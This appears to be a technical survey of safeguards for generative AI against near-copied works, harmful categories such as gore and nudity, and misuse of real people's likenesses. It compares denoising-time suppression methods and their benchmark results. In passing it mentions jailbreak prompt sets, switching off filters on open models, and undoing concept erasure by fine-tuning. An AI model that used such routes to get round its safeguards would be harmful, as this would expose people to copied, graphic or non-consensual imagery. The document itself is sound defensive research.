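# Safeguards for generative AI against copied works, harmful categories of content and misuse of a person's likeness

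## Three ways to define a harmful output

Generative models produce new text, images, audio or video after training on very large collections of existing material. Developers, regulators and courts want to keep some of these outputs from reaching users. An image may nearly duplicate a photograph that someone else owns, show gore in a product whose rules forbid it, or put a real person into a scene that she never agreed to. A safeguard is any measure against such outputs, from cleaning the training data to blocking a finished picture, and every safeguard depends on some way of telling forbidden outputs from permitted ones.

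Item-level harm arises when an output is a near-copy of a specific existing work or record. Category-level harm arises when an output belongs to a broad class defined by its meaning, such as graphic violence. Person-level harm arises when an output depicts, imitates or exposes an identifiable person without the right to do so. Each type of harm needs its own membership test, a rule for deciding whether an output falls inside the forbidden set.

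### How the models work

Many image generators are diffusion models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes these as "nothing more than image denoisers". During training, the developer's software takes a clean image x, mixes in random noise ε, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts the noise well. The mixture is √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where a runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The user's prompt steers this process because a language encoder turns the words into numbers that the network receives along with the noisy image. At every step, the network's output also implies an estimate of the finished image, and the network is usually called a "denoiser" in that role. A safeguard can therefore check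 the estimate before the image is finished.

A language model produces text one short piece at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on the text so far, and the program picks one and repeats the process. Both types of model store the results of training in their weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

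An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, arranged so that similar content gives similar lists. A program can compare two pictures by computing the distance between their embeddings. Nasr and colleagues used the CLIP encoder to reduce 512-by-512-pixel pictures to 512 numbers each, which cut the computation needed to compare them by a factor of more than 1,500.

A classifier scores how strongly an input belongs to a class, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A low threshold makes the classifier flag harmless material (false positives), while a high one makes it miss harmful material (false negatives). "Detector" here means any program that makes such a decision, whether a copy matcher, a classifier or a face recogniser. A safeguard's collateral loss is the harmless outputs it blocks or degrades.

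### The three tests

The item test needs a finite list of protected works, z₁ to z_K. An output x belongs to the forbidden set if its distance from at least one of them is r or less. *Shielded Diffusion* (Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) describes this set geometrically, as the union of balls of radius r centred on the protected images. The centres are known, so the difficulty is choosing the distance measure and the radius. Plain pixel distance gave Nasr and colleagues many spurious matches, for instance between pictures that shared only a grey background. They eventually divided each image into 16 tiles and used the distance for the tile that matched worst.

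A category of harmful content, such as gore, can be defined by a score s(x) and a threshold τ, with an output x forbidden if s(x) exceeds τ. The score may come from a classifier trained on labelled examples or from another model that applies a written policy. Examples help to build the detector, but they are only a sample of the category, since nobody can list every gory picture and most do not exist yet. Somebody also has to decide what counts as gore, and NIST, the US standards agency, points out in its 2024 report on synthetic content that the people who label such material may disagree about what breaks the rules.

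Under the person test, an output is harmful if it identifies a particular person and lacks that person's consent or a lawful context. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) concludes from court cases that likeness depends on what viewers recognise rather than on any single objective trait. Consent is even harder for a program to establish. NIST says that consent to intimate images is "not typically evident or decipherable from the image itself", and that a person may agree to the making of a picture but not to its distribution. The same file can therefore be harmless on that person's own phone but harmful on a public website. The test also applies to text, such as when a language model gives out someone's phone number or guesses what illness they have.

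A developer can run the item test with the output and a list, and the category test with the output and a rule. The person test is different because two identical images can require opposite decisions, a problem that better image recognition will not solve.

### One generator, three requests

An image generator can return a near-copy of a photograph that occurs many times in its training data when a user types the photograph's caption. Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got an almost exact copy of a training photograph whose caption contained that name, at a distance of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They extracted more than a hundred such near-copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, including company logos. Nothing in such a prompt indicates that the output will be a copy, so the safeguard needs the photograph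 itself or a fingerprint of it, a measure of distance, and a radius within which an output counts as a match. A match alone does not prove a wrong, because the copying may be permitted. The Lotz photograph, for example, carried a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone redistribute it on certain conditions. Whoever compiles the safeguard's list of photographs therefore has to decide beforehand which ones belong on it.

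Suppose the user instead asks for a field hospital after a battle, with open wounds in close-up. The wording suggests that the image may be harmful, so a check on the prompt can block the request before the model generates anything. This safeguard requires a rule about how much blood is too much and whether medical or historical scenes are exempt, rather than a photograph or a name to check against.

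Companies have put much of their safeguarding effort into harmful categories of content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, gives results for prompts that the company wrote to provoke forbidden images. For violence and gore, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models that the card covers, produced safe images for 83.1% of the prompts. The safeguards blocked another 16.3%, and 0.64% would have reached the user as unsafe images. Because the prompts were written to provoke failures, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The card also has rows for sexual content, hate, extremism, self-harm and several other categories. It has no row for copied works, and it gives no separate results for compromising depictions of real people, which it groups under "Other" with religious figures and attempts to trick the system.

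The third request is for an image of a named private citizen, such as a schoolteacher, at a beach. The image contains no gore or nudity for a classifier to flag, and no protected photograph lies within distance r of it. If the user has an off-the-shelf model, the result will probably not look like her. Bariach and colleagues explain that a model needs enough images of one person to reproduce her, and otherwise tends to blend the faces in its training data. This offers her little protection, however, because fine-tuning techniques such as DreamBooth and LoRA let a user add a new face to an open model from sample photographs, and many hosted products accept uploaded pictures for editing.

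To handle this request well, a safeguard would need to know which person of that name the user means, what she looks like, and what, if anything, she has agreed to. The company that runs the generator usually has none of this information, and getting it means collecting face data from the people who want to be left alone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent. To keep intimate images off its platform, Facebook once asked people to upload those images to another Facebook tool so that it could recognise the images.

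Even a good copy matcher does not reliably protect a person's likeness. In a further example from Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion produced an entirely recognisable photograph of Barack Obama when asked for one. Each of the four nearest training images lay at a distance above 0.3, roughly ten times the distance in the Lotz case, so the photograph counted as a new picture under the item test.

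### Where a safeguard can act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content filters and other software. Some safeguards change the model, while others change only the system around it. Safeguards can act at five successive stages of a picture's life.

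- **Training data.** Developers can delete works, gory scenes or photographs of a person before training begins. Filters miss things, however. The makers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of captioned images, tried to remove explicit material, and investigators still found child sexual abuse imagery in it.
- **Weights.** After training, developers can fine-tune the model to refuse, or edit its weights so that it stops depicting a named concept, which researchers call concept erasure. These changes stay with the model when someone downloads it, though further fine-tuning may undo them.
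- **Generation.** The system can check the prompt and any uploaded image, or it can intervene in the denoising. The method of Kirchhof and colleagues does the latter: when the predicted final image falls inside one of the balls, the program nudges the process towards the outside.
- **Output filter.** A detector examines the finished picture and blocks it if it matches. Somebody who runs an open model on a private computer can usually switch this off.
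- **Distribution.** Platforms can take pictures down, read watermarks that mark them as synthetic, and share databases of hashes, which are short fingerprints of files already known to be abusive.

Bariach and colleagues argue that most of the harm from likenesses arises when they are distributed, since the user who made a picture knows it is artificial. This argument is persuasive for deception and damage to reputation, but less so for sexual images because, as NIST observes, a picture that everyone knows is fake may still hurt the person in it. In either case, the facts about context become available at distribution. A generator cannot determine whether the schoolteacher ordered the beach picture herself for a holiday card, but a platform that receives her complaint can at least ask her.

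OpenAI combines several of these measures. It filters its training data, has a language model check each request, runs a monitor over both inputs and finished images, and attaches provenance metadata and an invisible watermark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such layering "defence-in-depth" and suggests that it may be necessary because every safeguard has gaps. But layering catches a harmful output only if at least one layer has the information that the test requires, so adding more gore detectors would not stop the beach picture.

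### Suppression and removal

A safeguard can suppress an output, meaning it stops the output from appearing though the model may still be able to produce it, or it can remove the underlying information or ability from the model. Much confusion comes from treating one as a version of the other, and Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, wrote their paper to distinguish the two. Their subject is machine unlearning, a family of methods for taking something out of a trained model. The field grew up around the right to erasure in European data protection law, which raised the practical question of whether a company could take one person's data out of a model without retraining it from the beginning. With generative models, the goal widened to controlling what the models produce.

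Whether something can be removed depends on what kind of thing it is, and the paper defines three kinds. Observed information is data presented to the model during training, such as a sentence containing Susan's phone number. Latent information was not presented during training but follows from patterns in the data that was. For example, if one training text has Carlos going to Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan in Philadelphia, the model may generate the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are abstractions formed from many such pieces of information, such as Spiderman, Cubism and toxicity. Bogen and colleagues admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

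Strict removal applies only to observed information. The developer deletes the examples and trains a new model on the remaining data, which is often too expensive for large models. Some methods reduce the amount of retraining, and others approximate its result with weaker guarantees, but most were developed for classifiers and do not transfer well to generative models.

Even perfect removal of material from the training data may not change a model's outputs much. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, none of which are unlicensed reproductions of Mickey Mouse. But the training set includes people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a picture that a court could find substantially similar to the character. To stop a model from producing Spiderman, a developer might remove comic books,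 spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form from the training data, but the model would then be useless for many other things. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) concludes that judging an unlearned model by its resemblance to a retrained one, as earlier work did, is insufficient for systems with open-ended, partly random outputs.

Suppression, by contrast, can reach latent information and concepts, with varying success, but it only makes the unwanted output less likely. The material may remain in the weights, and a user can sometimes reintroduce missing information through the prompt. A filter that blocks Spiderman also has to recognise him, and its developers probably trained it on pictures of him, so information removed from the model remains elsewhere in the system. Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

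Whether a case calls for deleting training data or suppressing outputs depends on the complaint. If the schoolteacher objects that a company trained on her photographs without asking, an output filter won't resolve her complaint. If she objects to the beach picture, deleting her photographs from the training set may not resolve it either. The law has sometimes accepted suppression. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google should hide certain search results from users in the member states, without necessarily requiring it to erase the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues suspect that interested parties often care about suppression, and this seems right for the three requests, since each problem starts with something the generator shows.

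The requests do not correspond one-to-one with the three kinds of information, though. A near-copied photograph is observed information, so the developer at least has a definite target to remove, if it can find every duplicate. Gore is a higher-order concept, and no finite set of deletions defines it. A request about a person can involve more than one kind of information. Her photographs are observed, but a model might infer her state of health from data about people who resemble her, and it may receive an image of her face only when a user uploads one.

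Researchers on unlearning mostly use a coarser division. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) separates methods that target chosen training examples from methods that target a concept, meaning anything "related to X". *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) lists artistic style, nudity and a celebrity's likeness together as concepts. This grouping makes sense for designing a method, because a prompt can call up any of the three. But it obscures the role of permission, which can matter for a person's likeness but doesn't affect whether a picture is gory.

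Still, the coarse division suggests that developers might avoid some duplicate work. The nudge that Kirchhof and colleagues apply during denoising requires a set of reference images and a radius, and its calculation doesn't depend on why an image is in the set. A method is harm-agnostic if it steers a model away from unwanted outputs in the same way whatever harm they represent. If such a method worked, developers could build it once. They would still need to obtain the reference images, the detector, the threshold and the facts about consent. This leaves open which parts of a safeguard the three tests can share and which parts each test needs for itself.

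## How one suppression method is applied to any harm

A harm-agnostic method starts from a negation set, a list of example images or texts that the model should stay away from. The main versions differ in how they measure the output's closeness to these examples and how strongly they push it away from them.

### A ball around each protected image

Kirchhof and colleagues call their method SPELL, short for "sparse repellency". If the predicted final image, x̂, lies inside the ball around a protected image z_k, the program adds the smallest correction that takes it back to the surface. Over the whole list, the correction is

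Δ = Σ_k max(0, r/‖x̂ − z_k‖ − 1) · (x̂ − z_k).

The last factor gives the direction, which is directly away from the protected image, and the "max" makes the push zero outside the ball. Suppose r is 10 and the prediction is at distance 6. Then 10/6 − 1 is two-thirds, and two-thirds of 6 is 4, so the program pushes the prediction 4 units outwards, to a distance of 10. The program then takes an ordinary denoising step towards the corrected prediction, and the network predicts again.

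The method needs no retraining, and it avoids having to generate complete images and discard those that land in a ball. Kirchhof and colleagues use the same formula for a purpose unrelated to harm, putting a model's own earlier pictures on the list so that it stops returning near-repeats for the same prompt.

When the balls around two protected points overlap, their pushes can cancel and leave the prediction inside both balls. For example, if the points are at −6 and +6 on a line and r is still 10, the left point pushes a prediction at 0 to the right by 4 units and the right point pushes it to the left by 4, so it stays at 0. A prediction that starts slightly off centre, at 1, gets pushes of +3 and −5 and lands at −1, which is still inside both balls.

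Real images have thousands of dimensions, so some direction usually leads out of both balls. If the prediction sits one unit to the side of the line, the sideways parts of the two pushes add up, and four successive pushes move it out of both balls unless the network pulls it back between pushes. This may be why Kirchhof and colleagues saw no problem in practice even with 1.2 million protected images. But their proof guarantees avoidance only when the balls don't overlap, meaning that all the centres are more than 2r apart. They suggest merging overlapping balls or searching for a direction that leads out of the whole cluster, but both would make the method harder to scale.

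SPELL's guarantee requires that the balls around the listed images do not overlap. A few unrelated photographs can meet this condition if the radius is small. But a category such as gore fills a continuous region, which balls can cover without gaps only if they overlap, so anyone who uses SPELL to block a whole category gives up the guarantee.

Another limitation is that x̂ is an average of the finished images that could still emerge from the current noise. Early in the process, this average may lie outside every ball even though some of those images lie inside one. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that an exact method would need samples of those images instead of their average. They also tried a softer push that fades with distance, but they struggled to set its strength, and it disturbs images that need no correction because it never reaches exactly zero.

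### Subtracting the unsafe part

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, start from probability instead of geometry. Their method, Safe Denoiser, divides everything the model could produce into safe and unsafe images. A noisy image x_t could have come from many finished images, and a well-trained network predicts their average, E_data. Let E_safe be the average over the safe ones alone and E_unsafe the average over the unsafe ones. The paper's theorem is

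E_safe = E_data + β·(E_data − E_unsafe).

Here β is the odds that the finished image will be unsafe, given the current noisy image. If the probability of that is p, then β = p/(1 − p). The theorem follows from solving the weighted average E_data = (1 − p)·E_safe + p·E_unsafe for E_safe.

As a numerical check, suppose an "image" is a single number, safe images average 0, unsafe images average 10, and 10% of images are unsafe. Then E_data is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and β is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The formula gives 1 + (1/9) × (1 − 10) = 0, the safe average. If 90% of images are unsafe, E_data and β are both 9, and the formula still gives 9 + 9 × (9 − 10) = 0. A program with the exact values of these quantities would draw from the model's own range of images with the unsafe part removed.

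No program knows them exactly. The network supplies E_data. Kim and colleagues estimate E_unsafe as a weighted average of the images in the negation set, in which an image z_n counts for more if the noising process would be likely to turn it into the current x_t:

E_unsafe ≈ Σ_n z_n·q(x_t | z_n) / Σ_m q(x_t | z_m).

Kim and colleagues approximate the numerator of the fraction that defines β by averaging the same likelihoods q over the list. The denominator requires the same calculation over every safe image in the training data, which for a model like Stable Diffusion means billions of images at every step. They therefore replace everything they can't compute with a constant, η, and tune it by hand.

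This substitution is a serious limitation because the missing quantity changes with x_t, so no single constant is right throughout. In the paper's two-dimensional demonstration, half the correct weight let samples into the unsafe region, while double the correct weight emptied both that region and the harmless area around it.

The constant also limits the push. In the text-to-image experiments, the program replaces q with a Gaussian kernel,

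k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²),

which equals 1 when the two images coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. As the kernel never exceeds 1, the estimate of β never exceeds η, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.33 in one configuration. In the 90% example the correct β was 9. With a β of 0.33 the formula moves the prediction only from 9 to 8.67. The practical method is therefore weakest, relative to the theorem, when the output is almost certain to be unsafe, and it has to act before matters get that far.

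Kim and colleagues apply the push only early on, during about the first 220 of 1,000 noise levels, because later a weighted average of unsafe pictures acts as noise and spoils the details. When they combine the method with keyword-based safety guidance, they also switch the push off whenever the estimated β falls below a threshold, which creates a hard cutoff similar to SPELL's. They observe that SPELL, unlike their method, doesn't guarantee samples from the safe distribution. That comparison is fair for their theorem, but the program people can run has no such guarantee either.

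### One potential for both methods

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, derive both pushes from one function. They take the Gaussian kernel and define a potential, which assigns a height to every possible image x:

E(x) = k(x, x) + (1/N²)·Σ_i Σ_j k(z_i, z_j) − (2/N)·Σ_i k(x, z_i).

Statisticians know this quantity as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are. One of the sets here is the single image x, and the other is the negation set. The first two terms don't change with x. The last makes the height low wherever reference images crowd around x, so the landscape has a hollow at each of them, and the program pushes the prediction uphill. The slope is

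∇E(x) = (2/σ²)·Z(x)·[x − Σ_i w_i·z_i],

where Z(x) is the average kernel value and the weights w_i, which sum to 1, favour the nearest references. The bracket points from a weighted average of unsafe images to the current prediction. This is the direction in which the practical Safe Denoiser pushes, if both use the same bandwidth, so the two methods differ only in the length and timing of their steps.

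The link to SPELL is looser. With one reference at distance d, SPELL pushes by r − d inside the ball, and the potential pushes by λ·(2d/σ²)·exp(−d²/2σ²), where λ sets the overall strength. One can choose a distance d₀ and solve for the bandwidth that makes the two equal there:

σ = d₀ / √(−2·W₀(−(r − d₀)·d₀/4λ)).

W₀ is the main branch of the Lambert function, which inverts w·eʷ. A solution exists only if (r − d₀)·d₀/4λ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With r = 10 and d₀ = 6 that expression is 6/λ, so λ must be at least 16.3. At λ = 20, a bandwidth of about 6.1 reproduces the push of 4. Other distances give different results:

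| Distance from the protected image | SPELL's push | Push from the matched potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.8 |

*Safety-Guided Flow* describes SPELL as an instance of its own method with a cut-off at radius r, which would change only the last entry in the table, to 0. The difference at short range matters for copies. SPELL pushes hardest when the prediction nearly coincides with a protected photograph, while the potential is almost flat there, near its minimum, so it pushes only weakly. For a category, a push that reaches beyond r could be useful because it may catch unsafe images that don't closely resemble any on the list, though it will also disturb more harmless ones.

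Safety-Guided Flow sets the bandwidth σ at each step, using the distances from the prediction to a few of its nearest references. It chooses σ so that the kernel drops to 0.05 at a typical distance among them. The developer doesn't have to choose σ, but no fixed distance counts as "far away", because σ grows as the prediction moves away from the references. If the references all lie at about the same distance, doubling that distance only halves the push, whereas with a fixed bandwidth the push would soon vanish.

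### The case for pushing early

All three methods intervene mainly near the start of generation, when the rough layout of the picture forms. *Safety-Guided Flow* gives a mathematical reason for this, based on the control barrier functions that robotics engineers use to keep a machine away from obstacles. Let h(x) be positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. Both the model's denoising and the push change the image. The paper assumes that, near the boundary between safe and unsafe, the push raises h at a rate of at least μ per unit of strength, and that denoising changes h at a rate of at most L·|h|.

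The theorem therefore gives each moment u at which the program might push a weight of e raised to the integral of L from u to the end of the window. If L is 2 throughout a window of length 1, a push at the start has weight e², about 7.4, while a push at the end has weight 1. If the total amount of push is fixed, the program should apply it early, because the rest of the process amplifies it.

The amplification depends on the direction in which denoising changes h, but the stated assumptions limit only how fast h can change. Suppose denoising draws safe images back towards the boundary, so h shrinks at the rate 2h. An early push then fades, and a late one counts for more. For an image that starts on the boundary and receives a constant push that raises h at rate c, the theorem guarantees a final margin of about 3.2c, but the true margin is about 0.43c. The theorem is sound where denoising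 moves safe images further from the boundary, which may well be the usual case, but the claim about timing has to be supported by experiments.

The advice to stop pushing after the early window also assumes that an image that has become safe will stay safe without help. This is plausible for overall composition but less obvious for details that may take shape later, such as a small wound or a face in the background. Kim and colleagues say that Safe Denoiser targets globally harmful images rather than details. *Safety-Guided Flow* also says that its argument doesn't fit some text generators, which fill in a few words at first and many more later, so the largest changes come at the end.

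### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called masks. It predicts a word for every position at once, rather than one after another, and fills the blanks over many rounds. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, apply the Safe Denoiser theorem to this process. The theorem carries over because the model predicts a set of probabilities for each position, and these also behave as an average. But the measure of closeness has to change, since words have no colours or coordinates to subtract.

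The noising process for text keeps each word with probability α and masks it with probability 1 − α. The likelihood that this process turned a reference text into the current draft is therefore α^m·(1 − α)^u, where m is the number of positions that match and u is the number still masked. If any unmasked word differs from the reference, the likelihood is zero. For example, if the reference is "call Susan at noon" and α is 0.5, a draft with "call" and "at" in place and two masks has a likelihood of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If the draft begins with "phone" instead, the likelihood is 0.

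That is too strict to be useful, because the draft is the model's own writing rather than a noised copy of a reference. Within a few rounds it differs from every text on the list, and the push disappears. Yusuf and colleagues therefore give each mismatch a small positive score. They also divide the logarithm of the total by the length of the reference, because a product of hundreds of small numbers would otherwise round to zero on a computer.

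Yusuf and colleagues also change the correction, applying it to the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.3, the unsafe references give it 0.8, and β is 1. The theorem's formula would produce 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.2, which isn't a probability. With the changed correction, the word's probability falls to about 4% if there is only one other candidate word.

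The program ignores the user's prompt when it compares the draft with the negation set, so one set works for every request, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. But this also means that a sentence gets the same treatment whether the question before it makes it dangerous or innocent. The comparison goes position by position, so if the model writes a sentence from the set one word further along, almost nothing matches. Yusuf and colleagues concede that their mixture of references can't represent how the words within a reference depend on one another, and they call the method "not a safety certificate".

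Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, go further and state that the approximation of β leaves the earlier program with no theoretical guarantee. For their successor method, they feed the model pairs of harmful and safe responses and average its internal signals for each kind. During generation, the program corrects a position only if the signal there is closer to the harmful average. They prove that the corrected prediction is exact for a position when the strength of the correction equals the odds that the position is unsafe. Nobody can compute those odds, and where the program makes no correction, the condition holds only if the risk is zero. This check also needs examples of both harmful and safe responses, much as a classifier does, whereas a negation set contains only things to avoid.

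### Pruning without a list

*Unconsciously Forget* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no negation set. Its method, UniForget, aims to stop an image generator from reproducing copyrighted characters and celebrities without naming any of them. It rests on the hypotheses that memorised content occupies a separate region of the model's internal space and that a small subset of the model's parameters produces it. If both hold, a developer can find out which parts of the model generate ordinary pictures and switch off the rest.

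"Ordinary" means 256 prompts from a large public collection of captions, which Jin and colleagues selected with GPT-4o so that none would call up copyrighted material. They attach an adjustable mask value to components in several kinds of layer, run the original and the masked model on the same prompts, and train the mask values to minimise

(1/n)·‖F(c) − F_M(c)‖² + b·(Σ_i m_i)/|M|,

averaged over the prompts c. F(c) and F_M(c) are the results of the original and masked models, each n numbers long. The first term penalises any change to the neutral pictures. The second penalises every component that stays on, where m_i lies between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and |M| is the number of components. To keep training smooth, m_i is a gradual function of an underlying value M_i, namely 1/(1 + exp(−(0.4·M_i + 1))).

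The weight b sets how much damage to neutral pictures is acceptable. Suppose there are 1,000 components, and switching one of them off would add 0.003 to the first term and subtract b/1,000 from the second. That component stays on at the weak and medium settings (b = 1 and b = 2) but is switched off at the strong setting (b = 5).

Nothing in the formula refers to copying. It does not distinguish a component used only for a comic-book hero from one used only for medieval heraldry if none of the 256 prompts involves either. A component that draws a celebrity's face but also helps with ordinary faces will probably stay. So UniForget does define harm, as whatever a small sample of harmless requests leaves unused, and that sample depends partly on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as sensitive. It is unclear whether the pruning removes the memorised material, because the loss measures only whether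 neutral pictures survive.

### What the settings assume

SPELL and related methods work without any record of why an image is on the list, but they aren't neutral between harms. Their distance measure, radius and bandwidth build in assumptions about what counts as the same harm. This argument is inferred from the formulas, and the methods' designers don't make it themselves.

The distance measure matters most. SPELL works in the compressed representation that most diffusion models use internally, where Kirchhof and colleagues found that images with similar colours and composition lie close together. Distance there is a reasonable test for a near-copy, but the wrong test for whether an image shows the schoolteacher from the earlier example. A photograph of her on a beach probably lies closer to a photograph of another woman on the same beach than to one of her in a classroom. Any radius r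 around the beach photograph that is large enough to include the classroom one would then include the other woman too. Distances from a face recogniser might avoid this, but the developer would then have to build a test for identity into the method.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose measuring distance with DINOv2, an image encoder whose embeddings reflect what a picture shows. This might work better for suppressing gore but worse for suppressing copies, since two independent photographs of the same bridge would count as closer together.

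The radius has no natural unit either. Kirchhof and colleagues used values from 20 to 200 for different models, because the models' internal representations differ in size. To choose each value, they measured the typical distance between images from one batch and tested 16 radii between zero and twice that distance. They used the radii to make the output more varied, and no legal standard such as substantial similarity played a part in the choice. It is hard to see how such a standard could determine the radius, because the same number means different things in different models.

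Kim and colleagues set Safe Denoiser's bandwidth to 1.0 or 3.15 for nudity, depending on which keyword-based method they combined it with. They set it to 13.15 for the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz that Stable Diffusion had memorised. At a distance of 10, a reference has a kernel value of about 0.006 with a bandwidth of 3.15 and about 0.75 with a bandwidth of 13.15. The wider setting for the portrait is odd, because a single portrait looks like a narrower target than nudity. One possible reason is that its reference list held only ten images, against 515 for nudity, so each image had to have an effect over a greater distance.

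Bandwidth can reverse the direction of the push. Suppose the two reference points are again at −6 and +6, and the prediction is at 1. With a bandwidth of 3, the nearer point dominates, the weighted average is about 3.5, and the program pushes the prediction left, into the gap between the references. With a bandwidth of 13, both points count almost equally, the average is about 0.2, and the program pushes the prediction right, out of the gap. A list of protected photographs needs the narrow setting, which treats the references as separate things with permitted space between them. The wide setting suits a list of gory pictures because it treats the references as samples of one forbidden thing. The right bandwidth can't be determined from the list alone, so whoever chooses it must first know what kind of harm the list represents.

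None of these settings accounts for consent. The Safe Denoiser theorem requires every image to be either safe or unsafe, regardless of who requested it or what the person in it agreed to. An operator could work around this by loading a different list for each user, for instance by including the schoolteacher's photographs in every list but hers. The operator would then be deciding on permission before denoising begins.

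## How the same method performs on copies, categories and people

Most published tests of harm-agnostic suppression cover nudity, fewer cover copied works, and hardly any cover an individual person. Many of these tests also measure collateral loss, usually with one of two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so higher is better.

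### Near-copies

The largest test used SPELL to protect all 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Kirchhof and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures with a model trained on these images (named EDMv2 in their table and MDTv2 in their text) and counted those within a distance of 60 of a training image. Without SPELL, 7.60% of the pictures (about 3,800) were this close, and the examples in the paper are nearly copies. SPELL reduced the share to 0.16% (about 80).

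Comparing each prediction with every protected image would take too long, so the program divides the images into regions and searches only the closest ones. The unprotected model took 2.43 seconds per picture. Searching one region raised this to 4.63 seconds and let 1.08% of the pictures through, while searching ten took 13.54 seconds and let 0.16% through. The pictures also became less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real photographs the model covers, fell from 0.242 to 0.160. Kirchhof and colleagues expected this, because some of the real photographs used for comparison lie inside the balls around training images.

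SPELL keeps generated pictures at least a fixed distance from the pictures on a list, and the test scores them by that same distance. The test shows that SPELL can apply this rule to an enormous list, but it does not measure how many copies a viewer would still find. A mirrored copy, for instance, may be far from its original by this measure.

To test Safety-Guided Flow on copying, Kim and colleagues made a model that was likely to copy by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then used the training images as the negation set. Their main measure is the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images, which only the most similar 5% exceed. It fell from 0.437 to 0.317 when the program pushed throughout the denoising, and to 0.328 when the push stopped early, which kept about nine-tenths of the reduction. Stopping early also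 improved the FID from 41.19 to 32.44, whereas the full push worsened it to 43.07. The CLIP score fell from 31.78 to 30.93 with the early stop.

The evidence that this model copied individual pictures is indirect. Kim and colleagues infer memorization because its outputs resembled the training images about as closely as those images resemble one another. A model that drew entirely new pictures of the same ten kinds of object could show the same resemblance. The drop in similarity shows that the push moves outputs away from the listed images, but not how many near-copies it prevented.

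Yusuf and colleagues ran a comparable test on text. They fine-tuned MDLM, a text diffusion model, on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 90% of each of 500 training passages, and compared its continuations with the real endings. Without protection, the overlap was 18.59%, measured over ten-word stretches with small differences allowed. The overlap fell as they raised the strength of the push to 128. Text quality barely changed. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference text, went from 0.515 at strength 2 to 0.511 at strength 128. They also report a substantial fall in the share of training passages that someone could extract within a fixed number of attempts.

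The negation set here held 500 or 1,000 passages drawn at random from the training data, and the test passages were also drawn at random. Many test passages may therefore not have been in the negation set. If so, the fall in overlap reflects a general shift away from the training text rather than protection of a chosen document.

### Nudity and other unsafe categories

Researchers often add a negation set to a safeguard that works from words. One such safeguard is Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which runs the network three times at each step: without a prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with a fixed list of unsafe keywords s. It combines the three predictions as

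x̂ = E(∅) + λ·[E(c) − E(∅)] − μ·[E(s) − E(∅)].

The λ term moves the picture towards the prompt, as in most image generators. The μ term moves it away from whatever the keywords describe, with a strength that the program recalculates at each step. SAFREE, another keyword-based method, instead removes the parts of the prompt's embedding that point towards unsafe concepts.

Kim and colleagues added Safe Denoiser to both methods and tested the combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safeguards. A picture counted as a failure if NudeNet, a nudity classifier, scored it above 0.6. The negation set held 515 images. They later repeated the test with Safety-Guided Flow, using the same images. The table gives the share of failures on three sets of prompts and the FID on ordinary captions.

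| Safeguard | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | Ring-A-Bell (79) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.809 | 0.797 | 25.04 |
| SLD | 0.881 | 0.629 | 0.481 | 36.47 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.354 | 36.59 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.297 | 0.353 | 0.228 | 36.83 |
| SAFREE | 0.601 | 0.353 | 0.278 | 25.29 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.469 | 0.207 | 0.127 | 22.55 |
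| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.423 | 0.164 | 0.051 | 23.73 |

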